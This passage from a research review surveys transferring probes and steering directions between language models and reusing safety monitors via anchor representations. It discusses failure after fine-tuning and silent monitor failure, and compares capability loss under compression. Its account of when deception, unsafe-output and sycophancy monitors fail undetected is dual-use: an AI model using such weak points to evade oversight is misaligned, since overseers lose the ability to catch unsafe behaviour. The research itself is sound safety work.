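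The maps were fitted on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia passages. Carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's margin over chance (AUROC minus 0.5). Carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. For a third concept, whether the model lacks an answer, carried probes kept 89 to 96 percent of the margin. Carried steering directions kept 30 to 79 percent of the target's own effect, measured as the increase in how often the model said it didn't know instead of giving a wrong answer.

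The figures for probes make the transfer look better than it is. If the target model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a carried probe that keeps 85 percent of its margin above chance has an AUROC of 0.90. The carried probe would rank a positive case below a negative one 10 times in 100 instead of 3, which is a substantial loss for a monitor that processes millions of conversations.

These results are consistent with the coverage account. The maps fitted neutral text with an R² of 0.48 to 0.70, but texts about the concepts with an R² of only 0.13 to 0.47. Sadeghi and Becker did not add concept texts to the training data, so their experiment cannot show whether doing so would have eliminated the losses.

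Poor coverage in the map's training data may also explain why some directions transfer badly between models from the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) carried directions for different languages between Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. On Bulgarian, the smaller model's own direction succeeded 31 percent of the time and the carried direction 1 percent. On Czech, the figures were 42 and 2 percent. Transfer was generally better for languages that were more common in a sample of web text. Training the map on too little text in the rarer languages would produce this pattern, but the two models may also differ more in how they represent those languages.

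### Model size and architecture

Oozeer and colleagues reported an early success in 2025. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer's team carried directions for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) between models with up to 3 billion weights. They trained their maps on each task's own data. Coverage predicts that this should work, since it is the same condition as in the third row of the table above.

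Agarwal (2026) found that steering across architectures worked for most concepts in larger models and degraded below about 1.7 billion weights. In Armstrong's study, the two targets below that size recovered 97 and 102 percent of refusal steering with the added prompts, so refusal steering can transfer to small models when the map has suitable data. Poor coverage may have caused the drop that Agarwal saw, depending on the data used to learn those maps.

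Agarwal's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that, overall, steering at the best strength had an effect in 71.0 percent of cases with carried directions, 68.0 percent with the targets' own directions, and 65.7 percent with a baseline. The difference between carried and native directions was not significant (p = 0.14). If the baseline is a control, even the native directions beat it by only 2.3 percentage points, so these figures also provide little evidence for or against transfer.

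*VERS* (2026) carried a direction that makes models reason more briefly from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to larger models with 8, 30 and 235 billion. The carried direction shortened their output by 30 to 35 percent. Random directions sent through the same maps lengthened it by 4 to 7 percent, so the mapping alone did not cause the shortening. The researchers tuned the direction's strength separately in each model, and all four models belong to the Qwen3 family.

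Transfer may be harder between more unusual pairs of models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether one model could use activations from another during generation. Its four models included FLAN-T5, which processes its input with one network and generates its output with another, whereas the models in Armstrong's study all use a single network for both. For pairs of single-network models, the learned map identified the correct target activation from a held-out set 45 to 50 percent of the time, well above chance, but the paper concludes that transfer during generation depends on the architecture. The study transferred whole activation states, which is much harder than transferring a single direction.

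### What a carried tool saves

A developer who can fit a map already has white-box access to the target, so carrying a tool over is worthwhile only if building one there would be harder. For refusal, carrying the direction over saves no work, because sorting prompts into harmful and harmless supplies all the labels needed to build one in the target. Armstrong and colleagues built a refusal direction in each target from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts that they had added to the map. It recovered 97 percent of the full effect, compared with 103 percent for the carried direction. The successful transfer is still evidence that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways.

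The other tools did reduce the need for labels. With unlabelled answers to 200 ARC questions, the carried correctness direction recovered 88 percent. The best direction the team could extract without labels from the target's activations on the same answers recovered −14 percent. Matching the carried direction would have taken about 25 labelled questions in the target. With only 10 reviews, a carried sentiment probe was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labelled reviews. Carrying a direction is therefore most attractive when labels are scarce and the concept does not stand out in the target by itself. That would be true of a monitor for deception or sabotage, provided the developer could cover its region.

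The experiment also gave carried directions help that a developer might lack. In the refusal tests, the researchers used each target's own direction to choose the strength, and for Qwen2.5-72B they used it to choose the layer too. That model's own direction had no effect at the middle layer used for the other targets and worked only at a layer three-quarters of the way through the network. A developer without a direction from the target itself couldn't check this, and could mistake a poor choice of layer for a failure of transfer.

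The tests were also simple. The refusal prompts were short, the researchers detected refusals by looking for set phrases, and the two largest models ran at reduced numerical precision. The researchers transferred only single linear directions and a linear probe. Armstrong and colleagues state that sparse autoencoder features and circuits are untested and may need a different kind of map. Circuits are hard to transfer this way because a map between two residual streams doesn't match individual heads or neurons in one model to those in the other.

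## Can a monitoring probe be reused without training a map?

A learned map links only one pair of models, so each new target needs another map. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested a method that needs no map. It represents each example by its distances from a fixed list of other examples, called anchors. The twelfth anchor, for instance, is the same prompt in both models, even though their coordinates have nothing else in common. Moschella and colleagues introduced these "relative representations" in 2023 and used them to connect encoder networks. Bakker and Louizos asked whether they could also be used to transfer a probe that monitors a language model's own behaviour.

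### Distances to shared anchors

Let h(x) be a model's activation for example x, and let a₁ to aₖ be the anchors. The relative representation of x is

r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ))], with s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

where s is the angle between two activations. The list has one number per anchor, whatever the width of the model. Rotating all of a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every angle unchanged.

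In this invented example, model A's activations have two dimensions and model B's have three. The anchors are requests for help with building a bomb, picking a lock and baking bread. Their activations are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) in model A, and (0, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 3) in model B. There are also two new requests, one about making poison and one about making toast. Their activations are (3, 1) and (1, 4) in model A, and (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 4) in model B.

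| Request | Model | Angle to bomb | Angle to lock | Angle to bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | A | 18.4° | 26.6° | 71.6° |
| Poison | B | 25.2° | 31.5° | 72.5° |
| Toast | A | 76.0° | 31.0° | 14.0° |
| Toast | B | 76.4° | 33.6° | 19.5° |

A probe trained on model A's raw activations takes two inputs, so it can't be used on model B. A probe trained on the angles might learn to subtract the bomb angle from the bread angle and raise an alarm when the result is positive. In model A, this gives about 53 for poison and −62 for toast. In model B, it gives 47 and −57, so the rule works unchanged. It works because the two models arrange the requests similarly, which the formula does not guarantee. If model B had placed poison close to bread, the probe would have let the request through.

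### Joining all the layers

A developer who uses one layer must still decide which target layer corresponds to which source layer. Bakker and Louizos avoid this choice by joining the activations from every layer into one vector before measuring the angles. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, but the final description has only one number per anchor.

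The cosine of the angle between two joined vectors is a weighted sum of the cosines at each layer:

cos(g(x), g(a)) = Σₗ wₗ cos(hₗ(x), hₗ(a)), with wₗ = ‖hₗ(x)‖ ‖hₗ(a)‖ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖)

Here g is the joined vector and l runs over the layers. Layers with longer activation vectors therefore count for more, and Bakker and Louizos did not rescale them. They compared this "global" version with single-layer probes whose depth they chose using data from the source models. Neither was consistently better, so the global version avoids the need to choose a layer, with little apparent loss in performance.

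### Choosing a source model

The trivia and safety tests used two Llama models, three Qwen models and one Mistral model, each with 3 to 8 billion weights. The third test, on mathematics problems, used a Llama, a Qwen, an OLMo and a Gemma model instead, because several of the first six models solved too few problems to be useful. Each model in a group served in turn as the target, with the others as sources.

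Bakker and Louizos report the average result over all the sources and the result for one source chosen in advance. To choose it, they tested each source's probe on the other source models and took the one with the highest average AUROC. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was the target, they scored Mistral's probe on the four remaining models. This method requires labelled data from every source model but none from the target.

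The target model has to process the anchor prompts once, without labels, so that the monitor can store their activations. The monitor also needs the model's activations on every example it checks, so the method still requires white-box access, even though it doesn't need a map.

### Results by task

In the trivia tests, the probe read the model's activations just before the model answered a multiple-choice question and predicted which option was correct. The questions came from TruthfulQA, SciQ (school science) and the general-knowledge part of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The 300 anchors came from the training questions.

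In the safety tests, each model responded to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety research dataset, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 3, a classifier model, labeled each response safe or unsafe. The probe used 600 anchors and predicted those labels from activations recorded while the model wrote its response. In the mathematics test, the probe used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right.

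The table gives AUROC. Its last column compares the selected source's probe with the target's own anchored probe, after subtracting 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing.

| Task | Target's own ordinary probe | Target's own anchored probe | Carried probe, average source | Carried probe, selected source | Margin over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, two options | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 100% |
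| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 59% |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

The paper reports that carried probes keep at least 85 percent of the margin over chance on average within each kind of task, but TruthfulQA and BeaverTails individually fall below that. Most of the loss comes from the change of model rather than from describing examples by their anchors, since the target model's own anchored probes do about as well as its ordinary ones.

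Models with the same width and depth can still have incompatible raw coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so an ordinary probe trained on one will run on the other. But probes transferred this way averaged 0.480 on the trivia tasks, no better than guessing, while anchored probes averaged 0.940.

In another test, Bakker and Louizos measured how much of the arrangement two models share. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match the two models' anchors using only the distances between anchors. They recovered 20.7 percent of the matches, against 0.16 percent by chance. Recovery was 47 percent within a family (on Toxic-chat) and 5 percent between families. Models from different families therefore share some of the arrangement, but much less than models from the same family do.

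### What the trivia probes may be reading

The near-perfect results on SciQ and MMLU may be weak evidence that a probe for truth transfers. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes to predict which option the model itself would pick, and these transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.983 to 0.999. The models picked the right option 96 percent of the time on SciQ and 87 percent on MMLU. A transferred probe that detected only which option the model would pick, and how strongly the model favoured it, would therefore find the correct answer on most of these questions.

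The same probe would do badly on TruthfulQA, where the questions tend to produce confident mistakes and the models were right only 69 percent of the time. Across the 36 combinations of target and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the success of transferred probes was 0.98. Bakker and Louizos conclude only that transfer may be less reliable for weak targets. Comparing the transferred probes with the target's probabilities for each option would test the simpler explanation. If that explanation is right, the probes would fail in the cases where a monitor for false answers is most useful.

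Models of different sizes show the same asymmetry. On MMLU, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-weight version, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe. The larger model's probe scored 0.505 on the smaller model.

### New families and new data

Bakker and Louizos then kept the probes and the choice of source unchanged and applied the probes to models outside the original group. Trivia probes transferred well to all three new models, averaging 0.902 to 0.944. Safety probes were much less reliable.

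| Dataset | New target | Unsafe responses | Target's own anchored probe | Carried probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | OLMo-3-7B | 1.0% | 0.951 | 0.792 |
| BeaverTails | Gemma-3-12B | 4.8% | 0.856 | 0.630 |
| BeaverTails | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5% | 0.852 | 0.575 |
| Toxic-chat | OLMo-3-7B | 9.0% | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Toxic-chat | Gemma-3-12B | 11.8% | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| Toxic-chat | GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | 0.731 | 0.669 |

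The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because a test set of 200 responses contains only about 2 to 10 unsafe ones. The standard error for GPT-OSS is 0.126. Toxic-chat has more unsafe responses. The result for OLMo on that dataset is good, but the result for Gemma varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 0.114.

Changing the dataset can lower a probe's score as much as changing the model. Within a single model, an anchored probe trained on BeaverTails scored 0.702 on Toxic-chat, and one trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.855 on BeaverTails. When the model changed too, the selected probes scored 0.651 and 0.796. Toxic-chat conversations lie slightly further from their nearest BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails conversations do from their nearest Toxic-chat anchor. This suggests that the BeaverTails anchors cover Toxic-chat less well, much as a map's training prompts can fail to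 cover a tool. In a variant of the experiment, mixing anchors from both datasets narrowed the gap between the two directions of transfer but lowered the average score for selected probes from 0.750 to 0.704.

Anchoring helped more in mathematics. Within the same model, anchored probes trained on competition problems scored 0.753 on grade-school problems, compared with 0.630 for ordinary probes. The selected probes still scored 0.705 when the model changed as well.

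### A comparison with a rotation

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) compared the anchored method with a learned map on 30 ordered pairs of models from four families. They fitted the map, a rotation, on 600 neutral sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and used the same sentences as anchors. Over four tasks, the median AUROC was 0.712 for anchored probes and 0.820 for the same kind of probe transferred with the rotation. A simpler probe, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, reached 0.878 with the rotation.

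The gap was wider on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which a crude filter would wrongly flag. At a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, the anchored probes caught 6.2 percent of the unsafe prompts and the rotated ones caught 50.7 percent. The simpler probe caught 40.6 percent when anchored and 81.1 percent when rotated.

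This comparison puts the anchored method at a disadvantage by using neutral anchors, since Bakker and Louizos draw theirs from the task itself. In the invented example, replacing the three anchors with sentences about geography could leave poison and toast at similar angles to all of them. The result shows that anchored probes do poorly with neutral anchors, but not which method is better when both can use prompts from the task.

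Alpman and Altun also found a limit that affects both methods. Carried probes worked well when the label depended only on the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. They did worse at predicting sycophancy, where the target changes its answer to match the user's opinion. For one kind of probe, the target's own version scored 0.82 and the carried version scored 0.62. Part of the reason is that models change their answers on different prompts, so a probe that has learned when the source does this will be partly wrong about when the target does.

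### After a model update

A probe can also go out of date when its own model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained ordinary probes for four safety tasks on a Gemma and a Qwen model, then updated the models without changing the probes. Duan counted an AUROC loss of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused large drops in 0.8 to 3.3 percent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and with related methods caused large drops in 43 to 54 percent of cases.

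New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Realigning the activations without using labels repaired all 111 failures Duan tried it on.

Bakker and Louizos repeated part of this experiment with two Qwen models and the XSTest prompts. After the models were fine-tuned on refusals, the AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.048 to 0.098. The AUROC of global anchored probes fell by 0.033 to 0.042 in the 3-billion-parameter model and by at most 0.012 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

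The anchors may not account for all of the benefit, because the global probe combined six layers, while the figure for ordinary probes is an average over six probes that each read one layer. Anchored probes that read one layer lost more than ordinary probes in the larger model, up to 0.130. An ordinary probe trained on the six layers together would show how much of the benefit comes from combining them. The task was also easy, since Duan found large drops in only 7.9 percent of cases for the XSTest monitor, compared with 57.1 percent for a monitor that detects personal information.

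### An alarm for rare events

AUROC does not tell a developer how many alarms will be real. That depends on three quantities: the base rate π (the share of responses that are unsafe), the recall r (the share of unsafe responses that the probe flags) and the false-positive rate f (the share of safe responses that it flags). The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

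At a false-positive rate of 10 percent on BeaverTails, recall was 82.0 percent for the target's own anchored probe and 63.5 percent for the selected carried probe. On Toxic-chat, recall was 65.9 and 53.0 percent, respectively. These drops in recall are larger than one would expect from the AUROC figures, because AUROC also counts performance at false-positive rates too high to accept in practice.

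Suppose the carried BeaverTails probe monitors a million responses, of which 1,000 are unsafe. It would flag 635 of the unsafe responses and miss 365. It would also flag 10 percent of the 999,000 safe ones, or 99,900. Its precision would be 635/100,535, about 0.6 percent, so a reviewer would read about 158 flagged responses for each unsafe one. About 5.6 percent of the responses in the experiment were unsafe on average, and at that rate the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 27 percent.

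The target's own probe would raise precision only to 0.8 percent, but it would miss 180 unsafe responses instead of 365. Nearly all alarms would be false with either probe, so a lower false-positive rate matters far more to the reviewers. For half of the alarms to be real at this recall, the probe could flag only about 1 safe response in 1,600. A test set of 200 responses can't measure a rate that low, since a single false alarm already amounts to about 0.5 percent.

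The reused probe could still be useful as a first filter. It would pass a tenth of the traffic, including nearly two-thirds of the unsafe responses, to a slower and more accurate check. An automated second check could handle 100,000 responses, but human reviewers probably could not.

These figures also assume the developer can set the alarm threshold correctly for the target. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to give a 5 percent false alarm rate on harmless prompts from a different dataset. On the safe XSTest prompts, the rate was 31 percent with a carried probe and 27 percent with the target's own probe. A threshold set on safe XSTest prompts gave a rate near 5 percent. A developer therefore needs harmless examples from the traffic the monitor will see.

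### Silent failure

Bakker and Louizos warn that transfer can fail even when the target model's activations clearly contain the property. On TruthfulQA, probes transferred to Llama-3.2-3B from five source models averaged 0.464, although that model's own probe worked well. All five failed, so choosing a different source would not have helped. In the mathematics test, the transferred probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. Trivia probes had transferred well to the same model, so success on one task does not guarantee success on another. Transfer can also fail in only one direction. On BeaverTails, Llama-3.1-8B's probe scored 0.829 on Mistral-7B, but Mistral's scored 0.429 on Llama.

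A developer without labels from the target would have trouble noticing that the probe had failed. When unsafe responses are rare, the developer can conveniently set the threshold to flag the top 10 percent of all traffic. In the example above, a working probe would then raise about 100,500 alarms per million responses. A probe that had failed completely, and flagged unsafe responses no more often than safe ones, would raise 100,000, so the number of alarms would look normal. But it would catch 100 of the 1,000 unsafe responses instead of 635, and reviewers who read 1,000 alarms would find about one unsafe response instead of six.

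Bakker and Louizos looked for a way to predict failed transfer without labels and found no reliable one. The agreement between two models' anchor distances had a correlation of only 0.15 with transfer success. The target model's accuracy was a much better predictor on the trivia tasks, but measuring it requires the correct answers.

A few labelled cases from the target would expose a complete failure. Suppose a developer has ten responses known to be unsafe and accepts the probe only if it flags at least four of them. A probe that flags 10 percent of all responses would pass this test about 1 percent of the time. A probe with a recall of 63.5 percent would fail it about 3 percent of the time. Detecting a partial loss of recall would take many more labelled cases.

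For some tasks, however, a new probe trained on those labels could replace the carried one. Alpman and Altun found that on XSTest, a probe trained on at most four labelled examples from the target matched one carried by their rotation, but matching it took 57 examples when the task was predicting which mathematics problems are hard. They recommend training a new probe whenever the original labelled texts are still available. But if a behaviour is too rare or too well hidden for the developer to collect examples in the target, the developer may not have even the ten cases needed to check that a carried probe works.

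## Do different model families lose the same abilities first?

After removing retrieval heads, Anand and colleagues found that models lost abilities in a partly shared order, but only across eight similar tasks and three models. Wang and Bagci (2026) ran the largest test of this idea in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaging the whole network instead of chosen heads. They applied seven kinds of damage to eight models and scored them on 16 tasks in four answer formats. They registered their main predictions in advance, each with a pass mark, so readers can see which ones failed.

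### Seven kinds of damage and four answer formats

The models were four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and one model each from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, the largest of these with 9 billion. Four of the seven types of damage were random: adding noise to every weight matrix, setting random weights to zero, silencing random neurons and deleting random layers. The other three were compression methods that developers use to make models cheaper to run. Wanda and SparseGPT prune a model by setting to zero the weights that seem to matter least on sample text. GPTQ quantizes a model by storing each weight less precisely.

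Each task had 300 questions. Some were very simple, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming a country's capital, looking up a code in the prompt or copying a nonsense word. Others came from standard tests of science, common sense and reading. The model answered every question in four ways:

- choosing between listed candidates, scored by the probability it gave each one
- writing the bare answer
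- writing the answer inside a JSON object, a structured format that software can read
- writing the answer twice, separated by a comma

The researchers asked the same questions in all four formats, so they could distinguish a fragile ability from a fragile way of answering. Earlier studies often confused the two.

### The fragility exponent

A model that knows nothing still scores 25 percent on a four-option test, so Wang and Bagci measured only the ability above chance:

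c = (a − κ) / (a₀ − κ)

Here a is the damaged model's accuracy, a₀ the intact model's accuracy and κ the score from guessing. If accuracy falls from 85 to 55 percent on a four-option test, c is 30/60, so the model has kept half its ability. They then fitted a simple curve to each model under each kind of damage:

c = exp(−n·h)

The strength of the damage, h, is the same for every task. The fragility exponent, n, depends on the task and doesn't change as the damage grows. In this invented case, the model keeps 60 percent of its ability on a task with n = 1, so exp(−h) = 0.6 and h is about 0.51. That value and each task's n determine how much ability the model keeps on the other tasks.

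| Task (invented) | n | Ability kept when h = 0.51 | Ability kept when h = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 0.5 | 77% | 60% |
| Name a capital | 1 | 60% | 36% |
| Add four numbers | 2 | 36% | 13% |

Doubling the damage lowers every figure but does not change their order. A list of exponents is therefore a task-level vulnerability profile that does not depend on the amount of damage, and it can be used to compare a model that lost two layers with one that lost a third of its weights.

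The curve explained 74 to 95 percent of the variation under random damage and 70 to 93 percent under compression. Wang and Bagci also split the logarithm of each exponent into a task part and a format part, which together accounted for a median of 89 percent of the variation between exponents. Changing the format therefore changes the fragility of all tasks by similar factors and mostly preserves their order.

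### Agreement between damages and between models

Two models share an order of failure if their task effects, the task parts of the exponents, rise and fall together.

| Comparison | Median correlation of task effects |
|---|---|
| Two random damages in the same model | 0.90 |
| The same random damage in different models | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Compression and random damage in the same model | 0.88 |
| Wanda in different models | 0.92 |
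| SparseGPT in different models | 0.93 |
| GPTQ in different models | 0.10 |

If effects are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.90 between two kinds of damage means that two randomly chosen tasks fail in the same order under both about 86 percent of the time. The target correlations in Anand's study imply 64 to 78 percent.

With only one model per family, the correlations between families for pruning and random damage were still 0.87 to 0.93, so the four Qwen models don't explain the agreement. A few extreme tasks do raise the correlations, because it is easy to rank copying a word against answering physics questions. When Wang and Bagci dropped the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation between compression and random damage fell from 0.88 to 0.73. That is still far above chance, since shuffled labels rarely gave more than 0.18. Anand's eight tasks all involve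 extracting facts from company filings, and a high correlation is harder to reach with a narrower range of tasks.

Agreement on single questions was much weaker. The order in which a model lost the questions within a task correlated at only 0.17 to 0.33 between two kinds of damage. Two random repeats of the same damage agreed little better, so much of the disagreement is probably noise that averages out over 300 questions.

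### Forecasting what compression removes

A shared order is more useful if it can predict how much accuracy a compressed model keeps. Wang and Bagci took the exponents from other model families and needed only one measurement from the compressed model, the strength of the damage. They estimated it from four calibration tasks:

ĥ = Σ nⱼLⱼ / Σ nⱼ², with Lⱼ = −ln cⱼ

Suppose two calibration tasks have exponents of 1 and 2, and the compressed model keeps 60 and 30 percent of its ability on them. The values of L are then 0.51 and 1.20, so ĥ is (0.51 + 2.41)/5, or 0.58. On a new task with an exponent of 0.5, the model should keep exp(−0.29), or about 75 percent, of its ability. If that task has four answer options and the intact model scored 85 percent on it, the forecast score is 25 + 0.75 × 60, or 70 percent.

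The table compares forecasts for the twelve tasks outside the calibration set. An error of 0.12 means the forecast was wrong by 12 percentage points.

| Source of the forecast | Median error |
|---|---|
| The model's own random-damage profile | 0.110–0.118 |
| Profile from other model families | 0.117–0.125 |
| Intact model's answer margins, with format effects from other models | 0.133–0.142 |
| Format effects alone | 0.171–0.175 |
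| Intact model's accuracy | 0.185–0.205 |
| Uniform decline, with every ability losing the same share | 0.200–0.213 |

The borrowed profile predicted losses better than an assumption of uniform decline in all 23 combinations of model and compression method. It did almost as well as the model's own profile, so a tester would gain little from damaging the target model too. It also clearly outperformed a forecast based on the intact model's accuracy. At least for these tasks, that answers the doubt that the shared order in Anand's result came only from starting accuracy. If it had, the accuracy forecast would have done as well as the borrowed profile.

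An error of 12 points is still large for anyone who needs to certify a model. Wang and Bagci set a limit of 10 points in advance, and every method exceeded it, although two random repeats of the same damage differed by about 12 points. The test also covered fairly heavy compression. When models kept at least 85 percent of their ability, which is closer to what a developer would release, the profile's predicted order of losses correlated with the actual order at 0.55 to 0.65.

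The calibration step needs questions with known answers. The researchers also tried to estimate the loss from three signals that need no labels, such as how often the model broke the required format. The best signal explained 38 percent of the variation in loss among models left out of the fit. Damaged models kept writing fluent answers in the requested form, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy.

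### Where the shared order breaks down

GPTQ is the clearest case where the order in which abilities fail doesn't carry over between models. Within each model, the GPTQ order correlated with the random-damage order at 0.53 to 0.90, but the median correlation between different models' GPTQ orders was only 0.095. If two models each followed their own random-damage order at 0.8, and those orders agreed at 0.9, one would expect their GPTQ orders to correlate at about 0.58. The cross-model figure is probably noisy, since it comes from only six pairs of models with three or four GPTQ settings per model. Even so, a tester can't rely on another model's order for GPTQ, and quantization is one of the most common ways to shrink a model.

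Long answers are a more serious limit for safety work, since much of what worries developers happens over long stretches of reasoning or action. Wang and Bagci added four long-form tasks (mathematics with written reasoning, coding, following detailed instructions, and calling software functions) and compared noise with Wanda pruning in four models. They required 75 percent of the 16 task-model pairs to keep their position to within 25 percentile points, but ten (62.5 percent) did. Mathematics became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models, while instruction following stayed among the more robust tasks in all four.

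The agreement between random damages may also be weaker in larger models. Within the Qwen family, it fell from 0.96 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.91 at 7 billion and 0.76 at 14 billion, then recovered to 0.84 at 32 billion. The drop at 14 billion may partly reflect a poor fit, because the exponential curve fitted layer removal worse in that model than in any other. Four sizes from one family are too few to tell whether the recovery continues, and frontier models are probably much larger than 32 billion weights.

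The order in which models lose abilities may also depend on the damage being spread across the network. As a control, the researchers removed consecutive layers near the end of the model instead of random ones. There was enough data for only three models. In two of them, the order correlated with the order under noise at about 0.54, compared with 0.86 to 0.87 between the orders under different forms of random damage. In Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was −0.04.

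In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested localised damage more directly by zeroing part or all of one weight matrix in one layer at a time. They used five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion weights. Another model then checked the output for 21 symptoms adapted from tests for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Symptoms appeared in 57 percent of responses after damage to attention and 59 percent after damage to the multi-layer perceptrons. Attention damage caused relatively more problems with word form and fluency, while perceptron damage caused relatively more vague, formulaic or off-topic text. This difference in symptoms was small on average and roughly doubled when the team zeroed a whole matrix.

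For each type of damage, the symptom profiles were very similar across the three families, with cosine similarities of about 0.94. These figures overstate the match, because symptom rates can't be negative and so even unrelated profiles tend to have a high cosine similarity. The stronger evidence is that attention and perceptron damage differed in the same way in all three families. This suggests that different models can lose abilities in the same order when the same type of component is damaged, but that the order depends on the component. If so, a profile from random damage would be a poor guide to what fails when someone disables one safety mechanism.

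Benchmark scores can hide how much the choice of target matters when the damage reduces them to chance. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied a small Qwen model that mixes ordinary attention layers with layers that use a faster substitute. The average benchmark score was 0.202 after removing all 18 substitute layers and 0.199 after removing 18 random layers. Both scores are roughly what guessing would give, so they could hardly have differed. Perplexity can keep rising after benchmark scores reach chance, and it was more than six times as high after the random removal as after the removal of the substitute layers. Wang and Bagci avoided this problem by fitting exponents only where a model kept between 3 and 97 percent of its ability.

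### What chance and format do to a ranking

Studies of compression disagree about which abilities fail first. Some found that models lose factual knowledge early, while others found that they keep knowledge and lose reasoning. Wang and Bagci examined 20 published studies and could recompute fragility rankings from 13 of them. In nine of those 13, the ranking weakened, disappeared or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format.

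Du and colleagues, for example, tested how models cope with longer prompts. Mistral-7B lost 34.2 points on grade-school mathematics and 20.3 on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. As a share of its above-chance score, however, the model lost more on MMLU (70 percent) than on mathematics (48 percent), because guessing alone earns about a quarter of the points on MMLU.

Answer format can cause the same confusion. Under random damage, the exponent for writing a bare answer was 1.5 times the exponent for choosing one. The ratio was 2.5 for JSON and about 8 for writing the answer twice. If a model keeps 60 percent of its ability when choosing, these ratios imply that it keeps 46 percent when writing the bare answer, 28 percent in JSON and under 2 percent when writing it twice. Most of the extra loss comes from failing to follow the template rather than from losing knowledge. At intermediate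 damage, 83 percent of the errors in the write-twice format broke the template, and 79 percent of those still contained the right answer. A study that compares multiple-choice knowledge with generated mathematics could therefore be measuring the difference between choosing an answer and writing one.

The count of nine calls for some caution because Wang and Bagci read some values from graphs, with errors of up to three points, and their own theory predicts that such disagreements should disappear. Two of the 13 rankings held within one format, and both match the shared order. One of them is that harder mathematics fails before easier mathematics. The shared order doesn't depend on the correction. When the researchers set chance to zero for every written answer, the correlation between damages was still 0.83, although choosing an answer then beat writing one in only five of the eight models.

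Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, found the same effect in an independent test. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights (from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and OLMo families) and ranked six abilities in each model by how much they were damaged. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. W was 0.92 on the raw scores and 0.62 after correction for chance. These values correspond to average pairwise rank correlations of about 0.89 and 0.49.

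After the correction, function calling and mathematics still collapsed in every family, to at most 7 percent of their original scores. The order of the other four abilities, which included refusing unsafe requests, varied between families. Function calling may rank so low partly because of its format. Most of the failed calls in the pruned Llama and Qwen models weren't readable as calls. In Wang and Bagci's own function-calling test, 68 percent of the new errors were format failures, and most of those contained the right function and arguments.

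Another large comparison found no fixed order. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned and quantized twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They measured how much each model's prediction loss rose on reference answers in mathematics, coding and question answering. The ranking of these three abilities by loss increase differed between series of models. Random guessing doesn't set a limit on prediction loss, so it can't explain the disagreement.

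The measure might explain the difference in results. Prediction loss averages over every token of the reference answer, so it can rise a long way without changing what the model would answer, or stay almost flat while one decisive token goes wrong. The mathematics and coding answers were also long, and Wang and Bagci's order was unreliable for long answers. With only three abilities, a small change in one can reorder the list. The results from Cheng's team therefore don't refute a shared order for short answers, but they make it unsafe to assume one for whatever ability or measure a safety tester cares about.

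### Mechanism or confidence?

If two models lose the same abilities first, they might rely on similar mechanisms with the same weak points, or they might simply assign high confidence to their answers on the same tasks. To test the second explanation, Wang and Bagci measured each task's answer margin in the undamaged model. This is the gap in log-probability between the correct candidate and the most probable wrong one, averaged over the task's questions.

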